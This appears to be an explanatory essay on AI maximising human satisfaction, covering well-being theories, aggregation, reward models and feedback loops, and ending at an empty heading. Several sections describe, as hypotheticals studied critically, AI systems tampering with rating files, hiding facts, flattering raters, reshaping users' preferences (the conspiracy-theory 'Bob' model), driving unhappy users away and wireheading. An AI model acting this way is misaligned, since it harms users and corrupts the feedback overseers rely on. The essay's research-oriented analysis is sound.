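# Should an AI maximise people's satisfaction or the things that make them happy?

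## What would it mean for an AI to maximise human satisfaction?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, or what is good for them. Most work in the field starts from preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) says that alignment is usually framed as the problem of making a system respect human preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this outlook "preferentist" and argues against it. A related idea is to build an AI that makes people as happy, or as satisfied, as it can. Yudkowsky notes in *Happiness maximizer* that people propose this from time to time; one early version would have used pictures of smiling faces as the AI's reward.

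*Brief Question about FAI approaches*, a forum post by Dolores about "friendly AI" (an older name for AI that is safe and beneficial), suggests a short procedure. The AI would build a model of every person and run the models through each future that its choices could bring about. It would ask the models how much utility they have, add up the answers over time, average them over people, and pick the future with the highest average. Most of the terms in this procedure need explaining, starting with "utility".

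### Meanings of utility

Such an AI should serve welfare, or well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat the two words as synonyms in *AI Wellbeing*. The phrase "for that person" distinguishes well-being from moral goodness and from benefit to others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a donation to a development charity may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but whether it is good for the donor remains an open question.

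Economists and AI researchers more often write "utility" than "satisfaction", and they use it in different senses. The oldest is felt happiness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held that a person's good is the balance of pleasure over pain, a view philosophers call hedonism. He thought the value of an experience depends mainly on its duration and intensity.

A second meaning of satisfaction is getting what one wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists adopted this meaning because choices can be observed, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure. If a person always chooses tea over coffee, economists give tea a higher number, and the full set of such numbers is that person's utility function. These numbers need not match how the person feels. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure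 but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it each day would increase a simple count of an addict's satisfied desires, but it is hard to see how the addict's life would be better. Defenders of the desire view reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should take priority, or that only the desires of a fully informed person should count.

Satisfaction can also mean a person's own rating of their life, such as their answer to a survey question on a scale from 0 to 10. This rating is a judgement rather than a feeling, so the parent of a newborn may be exhausted most days and still answer nine. Writers disagree about how to classify it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts life satisfaction, along with pleasure, as part of happiness, while the philosopher L. W. Sumner built a separate theory of well-being on it.

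Dolores had this third meaning in mind. According to a later comment, the question for the models would be how satisfied they are with their lives compared with the average. One critic objected that human preferences are too inconsistent to yield a utility function, and another commenter pointed out that utility functions encode what an agent prefers, not how happy it is. Both remarks concern the second meaning. Dolores answered that "utility" was only shorthand, and that one could still build a machine to maximise the number of happy people.

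Felt happiness, satisfied desires and life ratings all depend on the person's own feelings or attitudes. Objective list theories hold instead that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. People who doubt that only pleasure is good for us often cite the experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Critics of desire theories use the example of a brilliant mathematician who, with full information, wants above all to count blades of grass. The standard objection to objective lists is that they are elitist, because somebody has to tell others what is good for them. A common compromise is to count an item on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

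An AI developer cannot avoid this dispute by measuring happiness more carefully, because even a perfect measure would not settle what happiness is or what ultimately benefits a person. The philosopher Chris Heathwood treats these as separate questions.

### Adding people together

Most actions of a widely used AI affect many people with conflicting preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes alignment in this case as a problem of social choice, or how to combine those preferences into one decision. The simplest answer is to maximise global utility, which is everyone's utility combined into one number, usually a sum or an average.

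*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives a typical formula. Suppose a population contains n types of people, that a share p₁ of it belongs to the first type, p₂ to the second and so on, and that uᵢ is the utility which a person of type i gets from the result. Then

W = p₁·E[u₁] + p₂·E[u₂] + … + pₙ·E[uₙ]

where E stands for the expected value, since nobody knows in advance exactly how things will turn out. The paper calls W a sum, but because the shares add up to one it is also the average over the population.

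Total and average utility rank all outcomes the same way if the number of people is fixed, but can rank them differently if an AI can change that number. For example, 1,000 people with a utility of 8 each have a total of 8,000, while 20,000 people with 0.5 each have a higher total, 10,000, but a lower average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines both goals for a very powerful AI, with consumption as the source of utility. The AI that maximises the total would fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living, a result that Parfit named the "repugnant conclusion". The AI that maximises the average would prefer a small population, and the paper notes that it could use methods ranging from birth control to killing. A third AI in the paper considers only the worst-off person and redistributes until everyone has the same.

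The phrase "global utility" has no settled meaning in writing about alignment. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses "global utility function" for a single coherent objective shared by all of humanity, and argues that no such objective exists. Research on groups of cooperating programs uses a related term, "world utility". In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, it can be any quantity that rises when the individual agents' utilities rise. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, it is the goal set for the whole group, and each program also has its own private utility.

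People disagree about whether different people's scores can be added up at all. The problem is clearest for utility as economists use the term, where the numbers only represent choices. Suppose Ana's utility is 3 for a new park and 1 for a new pool, while Ben's is 1 for the park and 2 for the pool. The park wins by 4 to 3. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, the pool wins by 21 to 13. Yet the new numbers describe Ben just as well, because he would still make exactly the same choices, even between gambles. A critic of Dolores's post made the general point that choices determine a person's utilities only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, so there is no canonical way to average different people's utilities.

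Another participant proposed fixing this by rescaling everyone's utilities so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. The critic responded with an example of two people who have identical tastes, except that one also cares intensely about whether the Milky Way has an odd number of stars. If that concern takes up nine tenths of her scale, her everyday hopes share the remaining tenth. The other person's everyday hopes fill his whole scale, so they count ten times as much as hers, even though the two behave alike in every choice they will ever face. The critic thought it might be better to calibrate people's scales on a set of familiar outcomes, but did not know whether anyone had tried.

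Survey ratings have the advantage of a shared scale, but the scale may not mean the same thing to everyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that groups interpret questions and response scales differently, so people with equivalent experiences can give different answers. A step from 3 to 4 also may not be worth the same as a step from 7 to 8. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that life satisfaction is not interchangeable in the way money is. In its experiment, participants chose between societies with different averages and degrees of inequality in life satisfaction, without knowing what their own place would be. They were averse to inequality, which a sum or average of the ratings ignores.

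### How a trained system gets its goal

In practice, maximising human satisfaction means training an AI system with some measure of satisfaction as its reward. Reward is the number that the training process assigns to what the system has done. Training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that the system earns more reward.

People cannot score millions of actions by hand, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human approval. They then use its predictions to train the AI. This is how reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes this method as the standard approach to aligning AI systems.

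*Happiness*, in the online textbook AI Safety Book, describes a similar scoring model. Human annotators rated the pleasantness of many short written scenarios, and the model learned to rate new ones. It gave −4.6 to a scenario in which someone pulls a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. The textbook suggests a value of −6 for touching a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug, a dare that Amazon's Alexa once proposed to a ten-year-old. Taken at face value, these numbers make touching the coin to the prongs worse than diverting a train into someone. Such a model scores descriptions by what annotators would probably say about them, which is quite different from measuring anyone's welfare.

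A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people really want. Proxies are unavoidable here because, as Gabriel and colleagues observe, no instrument measures pleasure directly. Income is easy to record but often fails to translate into satisfaction with life. Answers to questions about well-being may reflect that satisfaction more closely, but they are harder to collect.

When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gabriel and colleagues retell an example from the 2016 article *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which a household robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess. In an ordinary home, seeing no mess is good evidence that the floor is clean, but the robot can also earn the reward by knocking a towel over its camera.

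### From action to report

Suppose a retired man who lives alone uses an AI assistant, and every Sunday the assistant asks him to rate his week from 0 to 10. The assistant finds him a lift to a weekly card game. He now has company, he feels less lonely, and on Sunday he answers 8 where he used to answer 6. The 8 goes into the assistant's training as reward. In general form:

action → circumstances → state → report → reward

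The action changes the person's circumstances (here, his company). Those circumstances change his state (how he feels and what he wants and believes). His state produces a report, which becomes the reward.

The assistant could also raise the rating without changing his circumstances. It could act directly on his state by complimenting him warmly a minute before it asks for the rating, or by gradually persuading him to expect less from a week. Or it could mention that most people answer 8, which might change his answer without even changing his mood. The trainers receive the same 8 in every case, so they can't tell from the number how the assistant got it.

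Wireheading is the extreme form of the second path. The term originally referred to stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with an electrode, and the AI Safety Book extends it to drugs and other ways of raising happiness directly while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Milder cases are harder to judge. A therapist or a consoling friend also changes how someone feels without changing their circumstances, and few people would object. Gabriel and colleagues warn that when people use an assistant every day, it may become difficult to tell real improvements in well-being from users' adaptation to the assistant, and that this adaptation can make the original measures useless.

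An AI designer can attach the reward at either of two places on this chain.

The first option is to reward the AI for reported satisfaction, which covers everything people say or signal about how satisfied they are, from survey answers to the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply. Dolores's machine belongs here because it relies on people's answers, even though the people it questions are simulated. This option is attractive because nobody needs to write down a theory of the good life. The post treats people as black boxes, and the AI only has to predict what comes out of them. One reply said that the second path, if nothing blocked it, would lead the AI to turn everyone into little cards that read "I am as happy as can be". Dolores had proposed a safeguard, under which the model of each present person must accept the future person as a continuation of themselves, but admitted that this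 condition would be very hard to formalise.

The other option is a feature-based objective, which scores an outcome by conditions that tend to make people happy rather than by how people say they feel. The AI Safety Book lists health, relationships, income and employment among the personal factors, and freedom, trust and peacefulness among those of a society. Hedonists can support such an objective as readily as objective list theorists can. Hedonists would include friendship because it causes pleasure, while objective list theorists would include it as good in itself.

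Under this objective, the assistant gets no credit for the compliment before the Sunday question, but it gets some for the card game. It gets the same credit if the man dislikes cards, unless the designer accounted for that. The designer also has to decide how much company matters compared with health or money, and the answer usually comes from people's reports. Gabriel and colleagues note that researchers often derive their "objective" indicators of well-being from subjective measures.

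## Why does maximising reported satisfaction create a feedback loop?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an AI whose reward would be human happiness. He refined the idea in a 2004 paper and again in 2008, when he presented it as a social contract. Anyone who wanted a mind far more intelligent than a human's would have to agree that it would care about everybody else's "long-term life satisfaction". A machine under this contract would need to learn what such satisfaction looks like in humans. Specifying long-term satisfaction rules out some forms of manipulation, since a compliment just before a survey question hardly affects how someone rates decades of their life. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard conceded that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected a separate objection, that the AI would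 tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but by then he considered it moot.

Hibbard described his error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system learns from rewards. He credited two earlier accounts of the problem, a page in Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. People want health or company, and a reward is at best a sign that the AI has provided them. When the reward comes from people's reports, the AI can seek more of it by changing either people's surroundings or the people themselves.

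Dewey suggested a different kind of agent, one that would consider all possible utility functions and weight each by its probability, according to *Value learning*, an overview on the forum LessWrong. Evidence about what people value would shift the weights. But the problem remains if people supply the evidence and the agent can influence them. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, looks at an agent that scores today's actions by the utility function it expects to have later. The post suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility, the design has a problem, even when the agent's only job is to flag 9s.

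### Four ways to raise the number without improving lives

An AI could raise reported satisfaction by helping people. It could also alter their answers, mislead them about the facts, change their standards or brain states, or change who gets counted.

An AI can raise a person's reported satisfaction by altering their answer, which leaves them no more satisfied than before. An assistant that asks a retired man to rate his week could offer to fill in the form for him, with a 9 already entered. A more capable system might write directly to the file that holds the ratings. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an AI that short-circuits its reward signal and so gets the maximum reward for behaviour its designers consider undesirable, and calls this a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law.

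Misleading the man is harder to detect, because he answers honestly. Suppose the assistant reads his post for him and never mentions that his savings are shrinking. He feels fine and his ratings stay high until the money runs out. A better survey would not help, since the survey already measures his satisfaction correctly. Training on people's judgements of a chatbot's answers can reward similar behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that such training may lead a language model to persuade its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

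A person can also come to ask for less even when she knows all the relevant facts. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing users' health worries produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice and supports her when she returns to fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

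Wireheading acts directly on the brain rather than through persuasion. Researchers also use the word for an AI seizing control of its own reward signal. An AI that wireheads people still depends on their reports, which it would no longer do if it controlled its own reward signal.

The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* says that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give people almost any values. If an AI must satisfy human preferences and can also change them, it does best by giving people the preferences it can satisfy most fully. The post calls a person changed in this way an "engineered fanatic", and explores a way of detecting an AI that would make one.

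One way to check whether an AI is changing a person's tastes is to compare its behaviour under two versions of its objective, one that gives double points for satisfying a lover of chess and another that gives double points for satisfying a gardener. If the AI cannot change her tastes, the doubling makes no difference to what it should do for her. If it can, the first version favours turning her into a chess player and the second favours turning her into a gardener, so a difference in behaviour would be a warning sign. But the comparison would miss an AI that instead makes her agree to anything it suggests, because that scores well under both versions.

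Average reported satisfaction can rise even if nobody's answer changes. Suppose five people use the assistant and rate their week 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. The average is 30 ÷ 5 = 6. If the two unhappiest users stop using it, the average rises to 24 ÷ 3 = 8, although nobody's week has improved. The assistant could cause this by annoying those two until they uninstall it. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a powerful AI that maximises an average and has more drastic ways to raise it.

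Whether adding up the ratings protects against this depends on where the scale puts its zero. On the original scale, the total falls from 30 to 24 when the two unhappiest users leave. On a scale from −5 to 5, the same five answers would be 4, 3, 2, −1 and −3, and the total would rise from 5 to 9 when those two users leave.

### Two kinds of loop

Raising the number in one of these ways makes the measurement wrong, but it doesn't necessarily create a loop. If the assistant enters a false 9 on Sunday, the man himself hasn't changed by Monday. A feedback loop begins when the AI changes a person's beliefs, wants or feelings, and those changes affect how the person judges what the AI does next. This can happen in two ways.

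In the planning loop, a single AI acts on the same person many times and takes later ratings into account. It may get a higher total rating by accepting a bad rating today if doing so turns the person into someone who gives good ratings from tomorrow onwards. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system must model, at least implicitly, how a user's preferences change to maximise its reward over time, because those changes are part of its environment.

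In the retraining loop, a company releases a model, the model influences its users, and the company trains the next model on what those users now prefer. This can happen even if no model plans beyond its next reply. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer reassurance and 40 prefer blunt advice. The company follows the majority and releases a model that reassures everyone. Half of the users who preferred blunt advice get used to reassurance and come to prefer it, so the split becomes 80 to 20. The company trains a second model on these preferences, half of the remaining 20 switch, and the split becomes 90 to 10. When the company trains its third model, 30 of the 90 users who prefer reassurance do so because of the first two models.

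Fresh data collected to update outdated preferences can reflect an earlier system's influence on people. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodically retraining a reward model may not free a person from an influenced state, because the person may ask to stay in it.

The two loops can also occur together. A company might train a system to look many conversations ahead and then train its successor on the resulting conversations.

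### A mathematical model of changing judgement

The planning loop is easier to analyse precisely. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

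Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world state s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′.
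- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives when action a leads from s to s′.

The same event can now have several scores, one for each cognitive state, so a designer must choose which state does the judging. One choice is to let the person judge each step as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. It tells the AI to maximise

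E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …]

with H terms in the sum. It sounds reasonable, because the person living through a moment seems to be the right judge of that moment. It is also close to what many recommender systems do when developers train them by reinforcement learning. Such a system usually counts a click as reward, and the person who clicks does so in their current frame of mind.

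Carroll and colleagues treat the person's mind, θ, separately from the ordinary state of the MDP. This makes it possible to ask what Alice today thinks of an action that would take place after she has changed. One could instead include θ in the state and keep a single reward function that depends on it, but they argue that the most straightforward way of doing this gives back the real-time objective. That objective still involves a choice of judge, but the notation doesn't show it.

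The paper's main example is about Bob, who is in either a natural or an influenced cognitive state. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives the same action +100. An appendix describes a second example with the same mathematical structure, in which doing nothing scores 10 in the first cognitive state and −100 in the second. Bob's scores are therefore:

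| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he scores the first step −100 and each of the remaining H − 1 steps +100. The total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If the AI always does nothing, the total is 10H. Influence wins when 100(H − 2) is greater than 10H, which means when H is greater than about 2.2. Since the number of steps must be whole, influence is better from the third step on:

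| Horizon H | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

This agrees with the paper's statement that influence is optimal for any horizon above 2. The AI adds up Bob's honest judgements, most of which he makes after it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, so it does not have to lie about his ratings or tamper with them.

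An AI can influence people without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player, who comes to like whatever task they do. At first, the player enjoys only delivering finished plates. Each plate requires three onions, so a player who enjoyed delivering onions would have three enjoyable deliveries per dish instead of one. Under the real-time objective, the robot can gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up, starts carrying onions and learns to like it.

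### How general is the result?

These examples are invented, and different numbers would give different answers. If influenced Bob gave only +5 for conspiracy theories, the AI would never gain by converting him. Carroll and colleagues therefore prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states. They assume that the outcome of every action is certain and that one action moves the person into the second state permanently. If the AI can achieve a higher long-run average score after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

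Making the change loses the AI a limited number of points, while the gain repeats at every later step. If influence loses 1,000 points and then yields one extra point per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the AI leaves him alone, but his case depends on the same kind of trade-off.

The theorem also does not show that the change is bad. The paper's appendix demonstrates this with a personal trainer example that has the same scores as Bob's story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she exercises, feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people who would object to converting Bob would not object to nudging Diana. Others would say that the trainer should leave her alone when she asks. Since the scores are identical in both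 cases, we cannot use them to decide whether either change is bad.

Defenders of the real-time objective could accept the arithmetic and insist that the AI ought to convert Bob if his scores are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires two disputed assumptions. The first is that a person's good over time is the sum of their good at each moment, and the second is that the scores of their earlier and later selves are comparable. They accept the first for their own analysis and stay neutral about the second. Comparing Bob's earlier and later scores raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's and Ben's utilities for the park and the pool, even though Bob's scores all come from one person.

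Natural Bob may have understated his objection. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first step so low that later scores would never make up for it, however long the horizon. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues use this contest to show that the scores would need some independent basis before anyone could safely add them.

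A shorter horizon would protect Bob, since an AI that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting him, but it would not prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that looks one step ahead will favour it, while a system with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon thus removes the incentive for some kinds of influence and creates it for others, and the effect depends on the setting. Other choices of judge lead to different behaviour and have their own weaknesses.

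### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

The calculation about Bob shows which policy scores highest, but not that training would produce that policy or that a trained system would care about the score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training in the common way, as a kind of search through possible policies for one that maximises expected reward. If the search succeeds and ratings are the reward, it should find whatever earns the highest ratings, including influence over the people who give them.

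The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with reward need not come to seek it, contrary to what people often conclude from this picture. On his account, reward is a signal that changes the system's network, making the system more likely to repeat certain actions in similar situations. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and he does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general.

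Turner describes a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin, with a human pressing a reward button when it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button affects its training. But it has never acted in order to press the button, so training has not strengthened any desire to press it. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the robot care about button presses instead and stop clearing rubbish.

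One reply is that training selects systems with high reward, so it should eventually select systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms that primarily want to pass on their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours an agent that wants to reach red things as much as one that wants reward.

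He also disputes the use of mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, because they rely on conditions that real systems do not meet, such as trying out every option. For example, a person who has never tried a drug will not necessarily travel to the other side of the world to get it, even if it might be extremely rewarding.

Bob's scores show how this could matter for influence. Suppose a system almost always does nothing but occasionally tries showing a conspiracy theory. Natural Bob scores the theory −100. At the next step the system does nothing again, and Bob, now influenced, scores that −100 as well. The two steps earn −200, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. A system that improves by small adjustments could learn from this to avoid conspiracy theories, and may never find the optimal policy of showing them constantly, which would earn far more.

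Turner says in a note added in 2023 that his essay addresses only one family of training methods, model-free policy gradients. As Everitt and Hutter explain, a model-free agent learns from experience which actions tend to lead to reward, while a model-based agent learns an explicit model of its environment and plans with it. A model-based agent that chooses plans by their predicted reward does pursue reward. AIXI, an idealised agent from Hutter's work, is of this type. Turner agrees that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning is becoming more like it. Everitt and Hutter expect more intelligent agents to come closer to ideal reasoning, but they also caution against inferring too much about practical systems from results about ideal ones.

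Other writers think the exception is much larger than Turner does. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. The first commenter on Turner's essay takes a middle position, agreeing that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything but doubting that they depart from optimisation in the particular ways Turner describes.

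Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about rewards and AI systems that chase them. They may therefore start reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward that it can strengthen, which the rubbish-collecting robot did not have. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

The dispute matters most for the planning loop. If an AI explicitly predicts people's future ratings and chooses its actions to raise them, the calculation about Bob applies to it almost unchanged. If Turner is right, fewer trained systems will do this than the common picture implies. But an AI could also develop a habit of influencing people without representing their ratings at all. When developers train a system on the total reward from long conversations, an early remark can get credit for a good rating at the end. If remarks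 that lower the user's expectations tend to come before good ratings, training may strengthen the habit of making them, even if the system itself never plans ahead.

The retraining loop requires only a model that affects its users and a developer who trains the next model on their judgements. It can occur even if no system pursues reward, and Turner's own account of learning is enough to explain it. In the example of the 100 users, the ratings strengthen the model's tendency to reassure, the reassurance changes the users, and the changed users produce the next set of ratings.

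Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include such cases. They compare how the person's judgement develops under the AI's policy with how it would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and they count any difference as influence, whether or not the AI was aiming at it. They consider it unsafe in many real settings to assume, as some earlier research did, that accidental side effects are generally less harmful than influence the AI has a direct incentive to exert. They give a simulated recommender system as an example.

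An unplanned loop can also change direction. The majority for reassurance grew because users came to like what they received. If half of the people who liked reassurance had instead grown tired of it, their number would have fallen from 60 to 30, and the company's next model would have given blunt advice. People's response to repeated exposure determines how fast the retraining loop runs and whether it strengthens or corrects itself.

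## How well do people's reports track their welfare?

Both kinds of feedback loop start with people's answers, which can be poor evidence of welfare even when no AI has influenced them. Psychologists and economists have studied such answers for decades, mostly through life-satisfaction surveys, and they know of several ways the answers misrepresent welfare. An AI rewarded for high ratings could exploit each of them.

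### Getting used to things

People often get used to good and bad changes in their lives, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, researchers long believed that genes largely determine a person's well-being and that people adapt to any change quickly and completely. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that a famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues is wrongly said to show that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that paraplegics were as happy as the able-bodied. Its samples were tiny, the disabled participants were significantly less satisfied than the others, and the lottery winners were more satisfied, though by too little to rule out chance.

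The Brickman study also compared different people at a single moment. As Clark, Diener and colleagues explain in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), paraplegics might have been happier than average before their accidents, because outgoing people may be more likely to take up the activities that cause such injuries. Their own study avoids this problem by using a panel, a survey that returns to the same people every year. It covers West Germans from 1984 to 2003, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated how much unemployment changed a person's rating, depending on how long it had lasted:

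| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

The baseline is being outside the labour force, neither working nor unemployed. Having a job added 0.23 points for men, so a newly unemployed man scored about one point lower than he would have in work, even after the researchers allowed for his lost income. Men who had been unemployed for five years or more still showed about two thirds of the initial drop. The figure for women unemployed that long is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because the sample included few of them.

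People adapted much more fully to the other events in the study. Marriage raised satisfaction most around the year of the wedding, and the effect then faded. The death of a spouse caused the sharpest fall, but most of it had gone after two years. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, Clark and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation. Failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't show that everyone adapts completely, and the evidence is especially weak for widowers because the study observed only 123 men losing their wives.

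Other researchers find less recovery. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of panel studies, lists divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability among the events that leave lasting changes in well-being. In *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2019) followed Australians through 18 kinds of event and found no adaptation to separation, serious injury or illness, or a major financial loss. Unemployment may lower people's satisfaction even after they return to work. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* reports on an East German study that began asking about unemployment in 1996. People who had been unemployed were less satisfied at all 16 measuring points than those who never had. The gap was still there in 2016, when only 2% of the group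 were out of work. But this study compares different people, and less satisfied people are more likely to lose their jobs in the first place.

Researchers disagree most sharply about how far people adapt to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel with a scale from 1 to 7, on which people who never reported a disability averaged about 5.3 and people who reported one every year averaged about 4.3. They estimate that people recover about half of the initial loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. According to them, the psychologist Richard Lucas found essentially no adaptation in the same data. They suspect that statistical methods explain the difference, since their evidence for adaptation is clearest when they compare each person only with that person's earlier self.

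An AI that maximised satisfaction over many years would use these recovery rates to decide how much each misfortune matters. On the German figures, it would count a man's death as about two years of lower satisfaction for his widow, apart from whatever the man himself lost. It would also favour people who adapt badly. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, ask whether a court should award less compensation to accident victims who are good at recovering, and whether governments should exempt materialists from income tax because paying it upsets them so much. They argue that a society has to settle such questions before it starts maximising, because it cannot settle them using satisfaction figures.

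People's reports also depend on what the survey asks. Kettlewell and colleagues measured both life satisfaction and recent mood, and the two measures shared less than a quarter of their variation. Marriage, retirement and the birth of a child raised life satisfaction but had no overall effect on mood. An AI would therefore have more reason to encourage its users to marry if it were rewarded for their life satisfaction than if it were rewarded for their mood.

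### What does 7 out of 10 mean?

Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10 before an accident, 5 soon afterwards and 8 again two years later. She may feel as good as she did before. Or she may have changed her scale, so that 10 now means the best life for someone with her injury rather than the best life she can imagine. In that case the second 8 stands for a lower level of welfare than the first, and she has adapted less than her ratings suggest.

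Researchers have long known that people redefine such labels. Clark and colleagues cite work from 1971 by the economist Bernard van Praag, who asked people what income they would call "excellent", "good", "sufficient" or "bad". The more someone had earned in the past, the larger the sums they attached to these words. Van Praag called this preference drift.

A more recent method gives people calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everyone. If two people see the same picture and one rates its darkness 6 while the other rates it 8, they are probably using the scale differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) used such questions and found substantial differences in how people use scales. Correcting for them changed some standard results about well-being. To detect drift, researchers would have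 to ask the same people such questions repeatedly over the years.

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they used to be and compare their answers with the ratings they gave at the time. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik did this with data from several countries in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022). On average, people remembered their past as less satisfying than they had rated it. Happy people tended to overstate how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people how much theirs had got worse. Prati and Senik attribute this to biased memory. A change in how people use the rating scale could produce some of the same discrepancies, so recollections alone are a weak test.

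Survey data remain valid for some uses even when scales shift. Frey and Stutzer explain that economists can use life satisfaction to estimate the value of goods such as cleaner air even if individuals use the scale differently, as long as scale use doesn't differ systematically between people with clean air and people with dirty air. An AI assistant could easily violate this condition, because it talks to the same people whose ratings measure its success. If it often mentions how badly other people live, its users may start to rate an ordinary life an 8. Comparing them with people who don't use the assistant would then show a benefit that doesn't exist.

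### Contentment with little

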